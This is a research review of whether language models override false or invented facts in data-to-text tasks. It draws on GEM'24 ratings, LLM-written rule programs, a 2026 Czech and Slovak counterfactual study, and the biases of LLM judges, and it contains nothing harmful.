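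One possible explanation is that language models write clumsier sentences when the facts don't fit together. Another is that raters mark down implausible content, but mainly in texts that otherwise read well. RDFpyrealb's texts already sounded awkward, so a strange fact may have stood out less. In that case, RDFpyrealb's small drop underestimates how much odd content lowers the other systems' ratings, and subtracting it removes too little of that effect.

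The organisers also used four LLM judges, which gave SaarLST an average grammar score of 6.96 on both factual and counterfactual graphs. This suggests that the raters' reactions played a part, though scores so close to 7 leave little room for differences. For No-Additions, the LLM judges lowered SaarLST's score by 0.20 and RDFpyrealb's by 0.05.

Sedoc and colleagues also suspect that the way a text reads affects how people rate its content. The human-written WebNLG texts may be an example. Workers had originally checked that the merged texts contained exactly the information in the data, but the new raters gave them 5.05 for No-Additions, compared with 5.41 for RDFpyrealb on the same graphs. The human texts also scored below most of the language models for grammar and fluency. The original checks may have missed real errors, or the new raters may have marked the content down because the writing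 was awkward.

Even a real content error need not come from memorised facts. One text in the paper was generated from a factual graph in which Marcus Aurelius is a student of Alexander of Cotiaeum. The text describes him as Alexander's supervisor, which contradicts both the graph and history.

The Spanish ratings fit an effect of memory somewhat better. The three systems' No-Additions scores fell by 0.28 to 0.48 on counterfactual graphs, while their grammar scores fell by only about 0.2. OSU-CompLing's No-Additions score was 5.78 on factual graphs, 5.50 on counterfactual graphs and 5.84 on fictional graphs. But no purely rule-based system took part in Spanish, so we can't measure how much odd content alone lowers the scores. The two systems other than OSU-CompLing also machine-translated their English outputs, so their Spanish scores are partly a second rating of the same texts.

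### What the language models did with false facts

In *TeamSaarLST at the GEM'24 Data-to-text Task*, Jobanputra and Demberg (2024) expected that facts stored in pretraining could "overwrite" the prompt because the model assigns them a higher probability. To give SaarLST suitable examples, they first tried a search program that looks for texts with similar meanings. It failed especially on counterfactual and fictional graphs because it matched the names. They then wrote a program that matches only the relations, so an example about another dish can help with a false recipe even if they share no ingredients.

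Before the competition's ratings were available, one annotator checked the output of Mixtral and Command-R on 40 counterfactual and fictional graphs with more than three triples each. Mixtral scored 39 out of 40 for both No-Additions and No-Omissions, while Command-R scored 38 and 35. Mixtral's scores suggest that it did not often override the input with memorised facts, at least in this small sample.

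For comparison, if raters took off three points whenever a model replaced a fact, SaarLST would have to replace a fact in about one counterfactual text in six to lower its average by 0.47. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the check was small and included fictional graphs. Mixtral also failed to follow the format instructions in almost 800 of 1,800 cases, and the final system then used Command-R's text. Still, the check makes it harder to attribute the whole drop to replaced facts.

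In one printed output, SaarLST copies several falsehoods from the input graph, including that Horst Köhler, a former president of Germany, wrote *What Ever Happened to Baby Jane?* and that it came out on January 1, 1726. Jobanputra and Demberg criticise only the output's fluency, which they think suffers because the model can't determine whether the title belongs to a book or a film.

DCU-NLG-Small is more relevant to T5, which it uses to make text more fluent after rules have put every fact into English. Mille, Sabry and Belz so expected T5 to add and omit little, but raters gave the system the lowest content scores of all. Its No-Additions score was 0.39 lower on fictional graphs than on factual ones, and 0.57 lower on counterfactual ones. T5 may therefore have trouble preserving unfamiliar combinations of names and facts even when they are already in a sentence. Only the further drop of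 0.18 from fictional to counterfactual graphs suggests a conflict with memory, and RDFpyrealb, which has no memorised facts, had a drop of 0.06 there too.

The team also submitted the texts as they were before T5 rewrote them, but raters saw only each team's main submission. Rating both versions would have isolated T5's effect on false facts, because both came from the same rules and graph. Comparing DCU-NLG-Small with RDFpyrealb is less informative because the two systems use different rules.

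Flan-T5 caused another kind of error by sometimes dropping triples before GPT-4 received them. Huidrom, Osuji and colleagues (2025) found this when they examined the intermediate outputs in *DCU-ADAPT-modPB at the GEM’24 Data-to-Text Task*. The system scored 5.42 for No-Omissions on factual graphs, 5.21 on counterfactual ones and 5.35 on fictional ones. They didn't count the dropped triples, so we can't tell from these scores how often GPT-4 itself left out a fact because it was false.

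The ratings don't record whether the true value appeared in the text. The organisers have released half of the outputs and ratings, so a researcher could look up the true facts about each person in the counterfactual graphs and search the texts for those facts.

### New graphs about people on Wikipedia

The systems that write directly with language models did well on the new Wikidata graphs, while RDFpyrealb and DCU-NLG-Small did worse on them. Sedoc and colleagues suggest this may be because the language models were all trained on Wikipedia, which also contains most of the Wikidata facts.

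Given the scores by version, stored facts are unlikely to explain most of this advantage. The table shows SaarLST's No-Additions score minus RDFpyrealb's on each set.

| Graphs | Factual | Counterfactual | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | +0.20 | −0.27 | +0.16 |
| Wikidata | +1.01 | +0.57 | +0.86 |
| Change | +0.81 | +0.84 | +0.70 |

SaarLST gained almost as much on invented people as on real ones, and it can't have learned facts about invented people from Wikipedia. Better wording is a more likely reason for the gain than memorised facts, as it may have been for T5's gain on unseen topics. Rule-based systems, unlike language models, need new rules for new relations. Mille, Sabry and Belz had to write 57 new templates for their own rule-based system, which took about two hours. The Wikidata graphs may also be easier for language models because all the triples in a graph have the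 same subject.

The new Wikidata graphs help rule out leaked test data as the main cause of the drops. Memorised reference texts could raise scores on the factual DBpedia graphs and make the drop look larger, but nobody had published texts for the Wikidata graphs. The five systems with language models that entered both halves still lost more on the Wikidata graphs, an average of 0.51 points for No-Additions compared with 0.39 on the DBpedia graphs.

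RDFpyrealb, however, was less stable on the Wikidata graphs than its overall scores suggest. Its No-Additions score was the same on factual and counterfactual DBpedia graphs, but was 0.18 lower on counterfactual Wikidata graphs than on factual ones. Subtracting RDFpyrealb's drops from those of the language models leaves an average drop of 0.39 on DBpedia and 0.33 on Wikidata.

RDFpyrealb has no stored facts, but its BLEU score on the DBpedia graphs still fell from 26.4 for factual inputs to 21.7 for counterfactual ones. DCU-NLG-PBN's score fell less, from 29.1 to 25.2, so its drop alone is not evidence that it relied on memorised facts.

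On the Wikidata graphs, RDFpyrealb's BLEU score rose from 20.0 to 25.1, and nearly all the other systems' scores rose too, but human ratings fell. Sedoc and colleagues suspect a problem with the reference texts. The rise in RDFpyrealb's score makes that more likely, because the same rules produced both sets of outputs.

### Generators that language models write as code

Writing rules by hand takes time, so in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, Lango and Dušek (2025) had language model agents write a Python program that turns triples into sentences. The finished program runs without a language model, so it is another system without memorised facts to compare language models with.

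Five agents share the work:

1. A test engineer makes up sets of triples with matching texts, until at least three examples cover each relation.
2. A software architect plans the program as a list of functions.
3. A software engineer writes the functions one by one.
4. An evaluator runs the program and asks Llama 3.3 whether each output expresses its triples correctly.
5. A code analyst reads the failures and decides whether to rewrite particular functions or start again with a new plan.

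The process ends when the program passes every test or after 25 rounds, or 10 when GPT-4.1 writes the code. Lango and Dušek ran it three times for each WebNLG topic and kept the program that passed the most tests. They did this with each of four language models writing the code.

The programs average 168 lines, and most of the code groups triples and builds sentences. A language model could in principle write facts into such a program, but anyone can check the code for them. Two software engineers took an average of 9.6 seconds to find the line that had produced a highlighted word, whereas nobody can trace a word in BART's output to its origin this way.

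Lango and Dušek compared the programs with a fine-tuned BART-base and a prompted Llama 3.3 70B on the GEM graphs. Llama 3.3 also judged each text, answering yes or no on whether the text contained unsupported facts, omitted a triple or was grammatical. Each cell gives the percentages for factual, counterfactual and fictional graphs, in that order.

| System | Texts with additions | Texts with omissions | Grammatical texts |
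|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base, fine-tuned | 52.7 / 61.3 / 58.0 | 51.2 / 62.2 / 59.9 | 68.9 / 42.6 / 61.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 2.7 / 20.9 / 1.8 | 7.6 / 8.0 / 9.6 | 98.4 / 81.8 / 93.7 |
| Program by GPT-4.1 | 3.4 / 6.9 / 3.6 | 10.8 / 12.8 / 9.8 | 73.0 / 51.7 / 73.8 |
| Program by Qwen 3 235B | 2.6 / 7.1 / 4.3 | 4.0 / 10.6 / 6.6 | 73.0 / 39.2 / 63.2 |
| Program by Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.1 / 5.4 / 3.0 | 6.6 / 9.1 / 9.8 | 66.0 / 44.0 / 60.3 |
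| Program by Llama 3.3 70B | 5.0 / 7.0 / 6.5 | 12.7 / 13.8 / 20.8 | 63.3 / 41.9 / 55.1 |

The programs' scores show that the judge was unreliable on counterfactual graphs. The share of their texts that it rated grammatical was 21 to 34 percentage points lower for counterfactual graphs than for factual ones, although the programs applied the same rules to both. Some programs couldn't handle the GEM date formats, which may explain part of the drop. But the drop was much smaller or absent for fictional graphs, so the judge probably also rated some grammatical sentences as ungrammatical because they were implausible. The human raters had not done this with RDFpyrealb.

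### BART on counterfactual graphs

BART's results bear most directly on whether fine-tuned sequence-to-sequence models override their input. The judge found additions in more of BART's counterfactual texts than its factual ones, a difference of 8.6 percentage points. This difference averaged 3.3 points for the four programs, which leaves 5.3 points that odd content and the judge's bias don't explain.

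Most of that remainder also appears on fictional graphs, where BART has no memorised facts to draw on. The share of BART's texts in which the judge found additions was 5.3 percentage points higher on fictional graphs than on factual ones. The programs' average rose by 1.1 points, and subtracting this leaves 4.2. Only about one point of BART's increase is therefore specific to false facts about real entities.

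Omissions give a similar result. After the same subtraction, BART's increase is 8.0 points on counterfactual graphs and 5.5 on fictional ones. The increase was therefore nearly as large when the names were invented as when the facts were false. BART seems more likely to have struggled with unfamiliar combinations of names and facts than to have recalled true facts.

The subtraction is rough, because each text is counted only once, however many unsupported facts it contains. More than half of BART's texts already contain at least one. Additions are also only slightly more common with counterfactual graphs (61.3%) than with fictional ones (58.0%). If Lango and Dušek used all 1,779 WebNLG test graphs in each version, this difference is only just larger than chance could easily produce.

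This BART was also a weak model. Six experts examined its texts for 100 ordinary WebNLG graphs and found major unsupported claims in 40% of them and minor ones, such as misspelled names, in 22%. They found neither in the texts from GPT-4.1's program. Because BART made so many mistakes even on true graphs, a few extra ones caused by memory would be hard to detect. Its results therefore don't rule out that it sometimes overrides the input with memorised facts, and a better-trained version might behave differently.

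### The jump in Llama's additions

Llama 3.3 shows the pattern expected if memorised facts conflict with the input. Its rate of additions rose from 2.7% on factual graphs to 20.9% on counterfactual ones, but was only 1.8% on fictional ones. Subtracting the programs' average increase from Llama's leaves about 15 percentage points.

This number could be too high if the judge flagged texts for repeating false facts from the graphs, as GPT-4 had when it rejected a faithful sentence that put Chicago in Oregon. But the programs stated facts from the same graphs, and the judge flagged far fewer of their texts. Unless the judge was more likely to flag false facts in fluent sentences than in awkward ones, Llama's texts must have differed from the programs' in some other way.

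If Llama had silently corrected the graphs, its omissions should have risen too, because each replaced fact would be missing from the text. They rose only from 7.6% to 8.0%. The judge may have counted a replaced value only as an addition. Or Llama may have stated the false fact and then added a comment or explanation, which would count as an addition but not an omission. Lango and Dušek automatically removed superfluous text from its outputs, but such a step could miss a remark inside a sentence. Someone would have to read the flagged texts to tell which explanation is right.

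## Does disbelief cause errors? Nine models tested in 2026

Neither Axelsson and Skantze nor the GEM organisers checked what the models knew about the people in the graphs. Kochelka and colleagues at Charles University in Prague added such a check. They asked a model in one prompt to label a graph as factual, counterfactual or fictional, and in another to turn the same graph into text.

Researchers can then sort the texts by how the model labelled the input and by whether the input was true. Suppose a graph names the wrong founder of a small Slovak brewery. A model that has stored nothing about the brewery has no other founder to substitute. A model that labels the graph counterfactual may have stored the real founder, so it is the most likely to override the input. The labels can also help identify true graphs that conflict with a model's mistaken memory. Earlier designs treated these graphs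 as free of conflict. In this section, "disbelief" means only that a model chose the label "counterfactual".

Each model labelled every graph five times, with some randomness in its answers, and its accuracy was based on the majority label. Consistent labels aren't necessarily a sign of knowledge. Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, gave the same label all five times for 93% of the graphs, but it labelled 94% of all graphs factual.

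### Facts that people know in one country

The facts come from the Czech and Slovak parts of *CUS-QA*, a question-answering benchmark. Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers to write its questions about things that are common knowledge in their own country but largely unknown abroad. As a rough guide, at least 10,000 people should know the answer.

Kochelka and colleagues had one language model turn each question and answer into triples, and another assign a type to each subject and object, such as place, date or personal name. They then made counterfactual and fictional versions using the GEM organisers' method. This produced 1,023 factual, 912 counterfactual and 912 fictional graphs, with one to nine triples each.

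Using local facts reduces the risk that the models have already seen the test data. Models are also more likely to have stored some of these facts than others, so the labels should vary.

Some of the random swaps are absurd enough to recognise without local knowledge. In one graph, the name of the northernmost national park in the Czech Republic is "the main railway station building in Prague".

Nine models with publicly downloadable weights turned each graph into text in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language of eastern Germany with about 25,000 speakers. The models had instructions to use only the information in the triples and to preserve all numbers and dates exactly.

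That made 102,492 texts, too many for people to read, so an LLM judge scored them for faithfulness from 1 to 5. The main judge was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It was instructed to treat every triple as true and never to penalise implausible texts. A fully faithful text scored 5, a text with one small error, such as a wrong object, scored 4, and a text in the wrong language scored 1.

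### A penalty of 0.049 points

These are the average faithfulness scores for the 912 graphs that exist in all three versions:

| Models | Factual | Fictional | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (2 models) | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Medium (4 models) | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Small (3 models) | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| All | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4.44 |

Before rounding, counterfactual graphs score 0.049 points lower than factual ones, and fictional graphs score 0.030 points lower. The 95% confidence intervals for both differences exclude zero, so the differences are probably not due to chance in which graphs were chosen.

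If replacing a false value with the true one lowers a text's score by one point, the 0.049-point penalty corresponds to about one extra replacement in 20 texts. But scores also fall by 0.030 points for fictional graphs, where there is no true fact for the models to recall. Only the remaining 0.019 points are specific to false facts about real things, which would correspond to about one replacement in 50 texts.

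Two other results make memory a doubtful explanation. Counterfactual graphs lowered fluency by 0.071, more than they lowered faithfulness, just as they lowered grammar scores in the GEM ratings. Memory shouldn't affect either fluency or grammar. The penalty is smallest for the large models, which have probably stored the most facts. However, large models may be better at following the instruction to use only the triples, which could hide an effect of their greater knowledge.

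Upper Sorbian lowers the penalty slightly. The small models averaged only 1.43 in it, mostly because they wrote in a different language, and a text that scores 1 can't score lower. These texts make up a twelfth of the data. Even if they contributed nothing to the penalty, leaving them out would raise it only to about 0.053.

### Sorting the texts by the models' own labels

If disbelief causes errors, the difference should be clearer when the texts are sorted by label. These are the labels that each model chose, along with its average faithfulness score:

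| Model | Labels correct | Labelled factual / fictional / counterfactual | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | 52.0% | 40 / 9 / 51% | 4.90 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 54.2% | 36 / 16 / 48% | 4.96 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.8% | 55 / 6 / 38% | 4.94 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 48.4% | 56 / 11 / 33% | 4.77 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.3% | 53 / 19 / 28% | 4.84 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 37.5% | 92 / 4 / 4% | 4.46 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 36.2% | 94 / 1 / 5% | 4.12 |
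| Tiny Aya | 33.1% | 9 / 78 / 13% | 3.66 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 35.3% | 74 / 20 / 6% | 3.49 |

Random guessing would be right about 33% of the time, and always answering "factual" would be right 36% of the time. The three small models' labels therefore contain almost no information about which graphs were true.

Here are the faithfulness scores by label:

| Models | Labelled factual | Labelled fictional | Labelled counterfactual |
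|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4.94 | 4.93 | 4.92 |
| Medium | 4.72 | 4.80 | 4.80 |
| Small | 3.88 | 3.64 | 3.44 |

For the small models, disbelief seems to cost 0.44 points, nine times the penalty for graphs that really are false. But Kimi also found more language errors in these texts, mainly sentences in the wrong language and triples copied without being turned into a sentence. It found them in 34.6% of the texts from graphs labelled counterfactual, compared with 20.6% for graphs labelled factual. If each of those texts scored 1, the average for the remaining texts can be worked out:

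- labelled factual: (3.88 − 0.206) / 0.794 = 4.63
- labelled counterfactual: (3.44 − 0.346) / 0.654 = 4.73

So the drop disappears, and the order reverses. The calculation is rough, because the same category includes texts that repeat themselves endlessly, which can score up to 3. Still, language errors seem able to explain most of the drop. The models also received the labelling prompt in all four languages, so a small model may have chosen "counterfactual" more often when the prompt was in Upper Sorbian.

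The medium models' scores show the opposite pattern, apparently because of Gemma 4 E4B. It has the lowest average in the group and labels 92% of graphs factual, which lowers the group's score for that label.

Comparing each model's scores across its own labels avoids this problem. Five of the nine models scored clearly higher on graphs they labelled factual than on those they labelled counterfactual. Qwen3.5 122B scored 4.92 and 4.88 respectively, and Llama 4 Scout scored 4.82 and 4.68. Gemma 4 E2B and Tiny Aya scored clearly higher on graphs they labelled counterfactual, and the other two models showed no clear difference.

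Kochelka and colleagues also sorted the texts by truth and label together, averaging over the models:

| Graph | Labelled factual | Labelled fictional | Labelled counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 4.47 | 4.47 | 4.34 |
| Fictional | 4.43 | 4.47 | 4.36 |
| Counterfactual | 4.42 | 4.46 | 4.35 |

Among graphs that the models labelled factual, the false ones scored 0.05 lower than the true ones. Among graphs they labelled counterfactual, true and false ones scored almost the same. The gap therefore appears where the models failed to recognise false graphs as false. If the models had been replacing false facts with memorised true ones, the gap should have been largest where they did recognise the graphs as false.

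The label is still associated with a score 0.07 to 0.13 points lower, whether or not the graph is true. Disbelief might cause this drop even for a true graph, if the model has memorised something false. But the prompt language could affect both the label and the score, and so could a confusing graph, which a model may both disbelieve and describe poorly.

### Telling the models to trust the triples

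The researchers then generated all the texts again with an extra paragraph in the prompt. In that paragraph, they warned the models that some inputs contradict common knowledge and told them to treat every triple as authoritative, without corrections, hedging or disclaimers. If silent corrections were common, these instructions should have raised the scores, especially for counterfactual graphs.

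Instead, average faithfulness fell by 0.012, and the order of the three versions stayed the same. Almost 89% of the texts received the same score as before, and nearly half were identical word for word.

The whole decline comes from Llama 4 Scout, whose score fell by 0.188. The other eight models gained an average of 0.009, with the largest gain, 0.121, for Gemma 4 E2B. According to Kochelka and colleagues, the largest changes reflect only formatting in Upper Sorbian, such as whether a model leaves in the vertical bars that separate the parts of a triple. Llama's lower score is therefore not good evidence that the instruction made it override more facts.

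The basic prompt already told the models to use only the triples, so the comparison shows that a second, more explicit reminder made little difference. It doesn't show how the models would behave without that instruction. A user who just asks for a short text about some triples might get more corrections.

### The same texts under another judge

Before settling on Kimi, the researchers had used DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, another Chinese model, as the judge. They kept its scores for comparison:

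| | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people, 540 texts | 0.712 | 0.555 |
| Agreement with people, 108 held-out texts | 0.711 | 0.350 |
| Faithfulness penalty for counterfactual graphs | 0.049 | 0.177 |
| Fluency penalty for counterfactual graphs | 0.071 | 0.198 |

Agreement here is a weighted kappa, which counts larger differences between two scores more heavily. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by running DeepSeek on the 540 texts. Its much lower agreement on the held-out texts suggests that the instructions fitted the original sample too closely. Claude Opus 5 agreed with people most, at 0.776 and 0.755, but using it to score everything would have been too expensive.

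If DeepSeek had been the only judge, the study would have found a penalty more than three times as large and could have reported a clear conflict with memory. The judges differ even more on some types of error. For the two large models, DeepSeek found unsupported information in 3.2% of texts from graphs the models had labelled factual and 10.7% of texts from graphs they had labelled counterfactual. Kimi found it in 0.6% and 0.7%, respectively.

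This was hard to see from DeepSeek's overall agreement with the human scores, since 81% of its scores on the 540 texts were within one point of the human score. A judge's random mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of texts, but a tendency to score texts from one kind of graph more harshly doesn't, and it looks exactly like a difference between the generated texts.

Kimi has a similar bias. On the 648 texts that people also rated, its scores were higher than theirs by 0.35 points for factual graphs, 0.25 for fictional ones and 0.16 for counterfactual ones. So if people had rated factual and counterfactual texts equally, Kimi would have scored the factual ones 0.19 higher. This difference can't simply be subtracted from the penalty, because the researchers deliberately chose a sample with many flawed texts and Kimi's bias is probably smaller on the full set. But a bias about a quarter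 as large would be enough to produce the whole penalty of 0.049.

One possible explanation is that judges give lower scores to texts they disbelieve. The researchers tested this in two ways. They first told the judges which kind of graph each text came from. DeepSeek's scores for counterfactual texts rose by 0.25 points, and its scores for factual texts hardly changed. But its agreement with people fell, so the information made it too generous. Kimi's scores changed only slightly more than they did when it judged the same texts twice with the same prompt.

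Both judges then labelled the texts as factual, counterfactual or fictional, but neither did so reliably. Kimi labelled 44% of the texts from factual graphs as counterfactual. It scored the texts it labelled counterfactual 0.33 points lower than those it labelled factual, but the gap in people's scores for the same texts was 0.57 points. So disbelief didn't make Kimi harsher than people, and the cause of its bias remains unclear. Kimi may overlook more errors in texts about true facts, since an unsupported detail is harder to notice when it is true.

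Stored facts clearly can bias other judges. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked judges whether an answer matched a reference answer, after replacing the correct reference with a wrong one. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell by up to 48.7 percentage points, while the newer GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8. The loss nearly disappeared when the wrong reference matched the judge's own answer to the question, which is good evidence that stored facts caused it. Stronger instructions reduced GPT-4o's largest loss only to 34.1 points, a much smaller improvement than switching to GPT-5.

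Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found a smaller bias when they compared GPT-4o with human annotators on 50 examples. Agreement (kappa) was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the annotators, compared with 0.90 between the annotators. GPT-4o rejected one answer that faithfully repeated a passage's advice to use motor oil and sandpaper for toothache.

These results give another reason to doubt that Llama 3.3's additions jumped on counterfactual graphs in Lango and Dušek's test. Only one judge measured that jump, and nobody used human ratings to check whether the judge's bias differed between true and false graphs.

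### Overrides that did occur

A few texts do show models overriding their input. Llama 4 Scout changed the date of the Battle of White Mountain from 2013 to 1620. This is much better evidence of memory than T5's correction about Amarillo, because general knowledge is enough to make 2013 look wrong, but only a stored fact could supply 1620. The date is one of the best known in Czech history, so the model had probably seen it many times in training.

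In another case, Llama received a graph that dated an album by the Czech singer Karel Kryl to 1848. It rejected the date because Kryl hadn't been born yet. Llama's text is unfaithful too, but it isn't a silent correction, because the reader learns that something in the data is wrong.

Tiny Aya received a single triple that gave "PIENAP" as the short name of Austria. It wrote that Austria, officially the Republic of Austria, is a country in the heart of Europe. Knowledge from the model's training overrode the false short name and added the official name, which was not in the input.

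Kochelka and colleagues didn't count such cases separately, but their error categories allow a rough estimate for the large models. A replaced fact should count either as unsupported information or as a wrong entity or value. Kimi marked each of these errors in 0.6% of the texts from graphs that the large models had labelled factual, and in 0.7% of those from graphs they had labelled counterfactual. Disbelief raised the combined rate by about 0.2 percentage points, or one text in 500. This estimate depends on Kimi's error labels, which the researchers consider less stable than its scores.

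### How much was there to contradict?

If the models had little stored knowledge to use instead of their input, a low penalty is weak evidence that they follow the input. Even the best model, gpt-oss-120b, labelled only 54% of the graphs correctly. This figure somewhat understates its ability to recognise false information, because labelling a fictional graph counterfactual also counts as a mistake. The model probably made this mistake often, since it labelled only 16% of the graphs fictional when 32% of them were.

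The original questions give a more direct measure of what the model knew. When Libovický and colleagues asked Llama 4 Scout the development questions in the local language, it answered 38% of the Czech ones and 33% of the Slovak ones correctly. The study seems to have used the same questions for its factual graphs, since there are equal numbers of questions and graphs in each language (530 in Czech and 493 in Slovak). Llama therefore probably didn't know the true fact in most cases where a graph contained a false one.

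If all nine models knew about 36% of the facts, and only those facts caused the penalty, the penalty would be 0.049 / 0.36 = 0.14 points where a conflict was possible. This is about one replacement in seven texts, which is no longer negligible. Subtracting the penalty for fictional graphs first reduces it to 0.019 / 0.36 = 0.05 points, or one replacement in 19 texts. The two large models have the same fictional and counterfactual scores to two decimal places, so this subtraction leaves almost no penalty to scale up.

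Sorting the graphs by label only partly answers the objection. It excludes many graphs that the models had no reason to doubt, and the large models still showed a drop of just 0.02 on the graphs they disbelieved. But a model can disbelieve a graph without having stored the true fact. For example, it could reject a graph that gives a national park the name of a railway station without having stored the park's real name. The models also couldn't answer "I don't know", and they labelled each graph as a whole, so the labels don't show which of up to nine triples they doubted.

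A better check would be to ask the model for the fact. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) first had 31 models complete true statements with no false information in the prompt. Some of the smaller models couldn't name the author of a single book in the test, so they had no stored fact to use when a later prompt gave a false author. Sun and colleagues were stricter, counting a fact as known only if the model gave the same answer to several differently worded prompts and rejected the alternative.

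Kochelka and colleagues could apply either check to their graphs and compare the scores only where a model knows the fact that the graph contradicts. The test would be more demanding with a model that has more local knowledge, such as GPT-5, which answered 83% of the Czech and 73% of the Slovak test questions correctly. The researchers also tried DeepSeek as a generator. Its scores differed by only 0.03 points across the three kinds of graph, but it is a less useful example because it labelled just 49% of the graphs correctly.

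To save time, the researchers turned the models' reasoning off or, for gpt-oss-120b, set it to low. Reasoning before writing gives a model more opportunity to detect a wrong date, but also to take into account that the prompt forbids corrections. Results from other tasks are mixed. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason step by step as a judge, its largest loss of accuracy grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points, but the losses shrank when the wrong references were more plausible.

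*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested generation more directly, by telling eight models to answer questions using only a document that contained a false answer. The models gave the document's answer 95 to 99% of the time and never the true one. They included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on, so reasoning doesn't necessarily lead a model to override its input when the instructions are clear. But each question asked for only one fact, so the result may not carry over to a graph with nine facts.

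## Facts the graph never mentioned: additions by fine-tuned and prompted models

A model can state every triple correctly and still rely on memory by adding facts that the graph doesn't contain. Tests with false graphs aren't designed to catch this, because an added fact need not contradict the input. True graphs are enough to detect these additions if someone compares each text with its graph rather than with the real world.

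Priyanka and colleagues made this comparison for six models. They fine-tuned T5-large and T5-Gemma2, a much newer encoder-decoder model from Google, and prompted four large language models with three worked examples per graph. Two LLM judges, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash, separately checked whether the graph supports every fact in each text, whether all names and values are correct, and whether all relations are correct. The table gives the percentage of the 1,862 WebNLG texts that failed, with DeepSeek's figure first.

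| Model | Unsupported fact | Any of the three failures |
|---|---|---|
| T5-large, fine-tuned | 12.5 / 7.8 | 17.5 / 12.1 |
| T5-Gemma2, fine-tuned | 15.4 / 11.2 | 23.2 / 16.4 |
| Granite 4.2 30B, prompted | 6.3 / 4.2 | 9.7 / 5.3 |
| GPT-5 mini, prompted | 3.7 / 2.2 | 9.2 / 3.4 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra, prompted | 4.9 / 2.3 | 8.5 / 3.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B, prompted | 3.0 / 1.5 | 4.5 / 2.4 |

The prompted models also did better on DART. The fine-tuned models had the highest numbers for added facts, but these are misleading because a badly garbled text tends to fail all three questions. For example, if T5-large gets a name wrong, the resulting statement is also unsupported by the graph. DeepSeek found unsupported facts in about 233 of T5-large's texts, and 146 of those also failed the other two questions.

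### What people found in 220 texts

To find out what the judges were measuring, one researcher read the texts that T5-large and Nemotron-3-Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter Nvidia model, had written for the same 110 WebNLG graphs. A second researcher reviewed every text that either the first researcher or a judge had failed.

| Texts with | T5-large | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Any faithfulness failure | 14 (12.7%) | 9 (8.2%) |
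| A wrong relation, name or value | 10 | 0 |
| An unsupported elaboration | 3 | 9 |
| An omitted triple | 11 (10.0%) | 1 (0.9%) |

An unsupported elaboration is plausible content that the graph doesn't state. The counts for each type of failure add up to 13 for T5-large, but its total is given as 14, so one count must be slightly off.

T5-large failed 14 times and Nemotron nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .36). T5-large corrupted facts and left them out, while all nine of Nemotron's failures were elaborations. The difference in corrupted facts, 10 against 0, is very unlikely to be due to chance (sign test, p of about .002). The difference in elaborations, 3 against 9, is less certain (p of about .15 if no graph led both models to elaborate). Nemotron's true rate of elaboration could be from about 4% to 15%, and nobody labelled texts from the other three prompted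 models.

### Why it matters that the judges missed elaborations

The judges flagged only one of the twelve elaborations. They had even seen an example of what to look for, because Priyanka and colleagues had put one in the instructions. It uses a graph with two triples:

- (A Loyal Character Dancer, country, United States)
- (United States, ethnic group, Asian Americans)

The example text states that the book "is published in English in the United States" and that Asian Americans are one of the country's ethnic groups. The graph supports the country and the ethnic group. "Published" interprets the vague label "country", so it is closer to filling in than to adding. But neither triple mentions a language, so "in English" is an addition. Because the novel is in English, a reader who checks whether the sentence is true, rather than where each part comes from, can easily miss the addition.

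Because of this blind spot, a judge's failure rate can match people's even when they fail different texts. DeepSeek failed 8.5% of Nemotron's texts on the full test set, almost the same as the 8.2% that people failed in the sample. But in that sample, people agreed with only one of DeepSeek's six flags on Nemotron texts and neither of GLM's two. The scores are good evidence that prompted models corrupt fewer facts than T5-large does, but poor evidence about additions.

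The human count is probably also too low, because the second reader had no reason to check a text if the first reader and both judges had overlooked an elaboration in it. Some readers would be more lenient, however, and count fewer additions. Across the full test set, the judges did catch one kind of addition, in which the model rewords a relation so that it means more. They flagged "plays for" as a rewording of the relation "club", which many people would accept, and "county seat" as a rewording of "largest city", which is a different fact.

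Some automatic measures aren't designed to detect additions. Zhang, Balalau and Manolescu (2023), in *FactSpotter*, trained a small model to decide whether a text expresses a given triple, and averaged its answers over the graph. A text that states every triple and then adds three falsehoods can still get full marks. Yet across the 16 systems in the 2020 WebNLG competition, FactSpotter's scores correlated at 0.96 with human ratings of whether the texts kept to the data. This is probably because the systems that left facts out were also the ones that added them, since the human ratings for those two faults correlated at 0.93. Omissions are no longer a guide to additions for a model like Nemotron, which omits almost nothing but still elaborates.

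### Additions by earlier prompted models

Additions used to be much more common. Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, tested three open 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-3.5. To avoid test data that the models might have seen, they downloaded new records between November 2023 and January 2024, covering weather, phones, ice hockey, health statistics and Wikidata graphs. A hundred crowdworkers and GPT-4 separately marked the errors in 2,000 texts. They marked a fact as "incorrect" if it contradicted the data and "not checkable", which corresponds to an addition, if the data could neither confirm nor refute it. The table gives the average number of errors per text, with the crowdworkers' figure first.

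| Model | Incorrect | Not checkable | Texts with an uncheckable fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 1.57 / 2.79 | 1.25 / 0.91 | 57.4% / 44.8% |
| Mistral | 2.03 / 3.23 | 1.12 / 0.54 | 49.6% / 31.8% |
| Zephyr | 1.44 / 2.84 | 0.77 / 0.40 | 42.2% / 25.0% |
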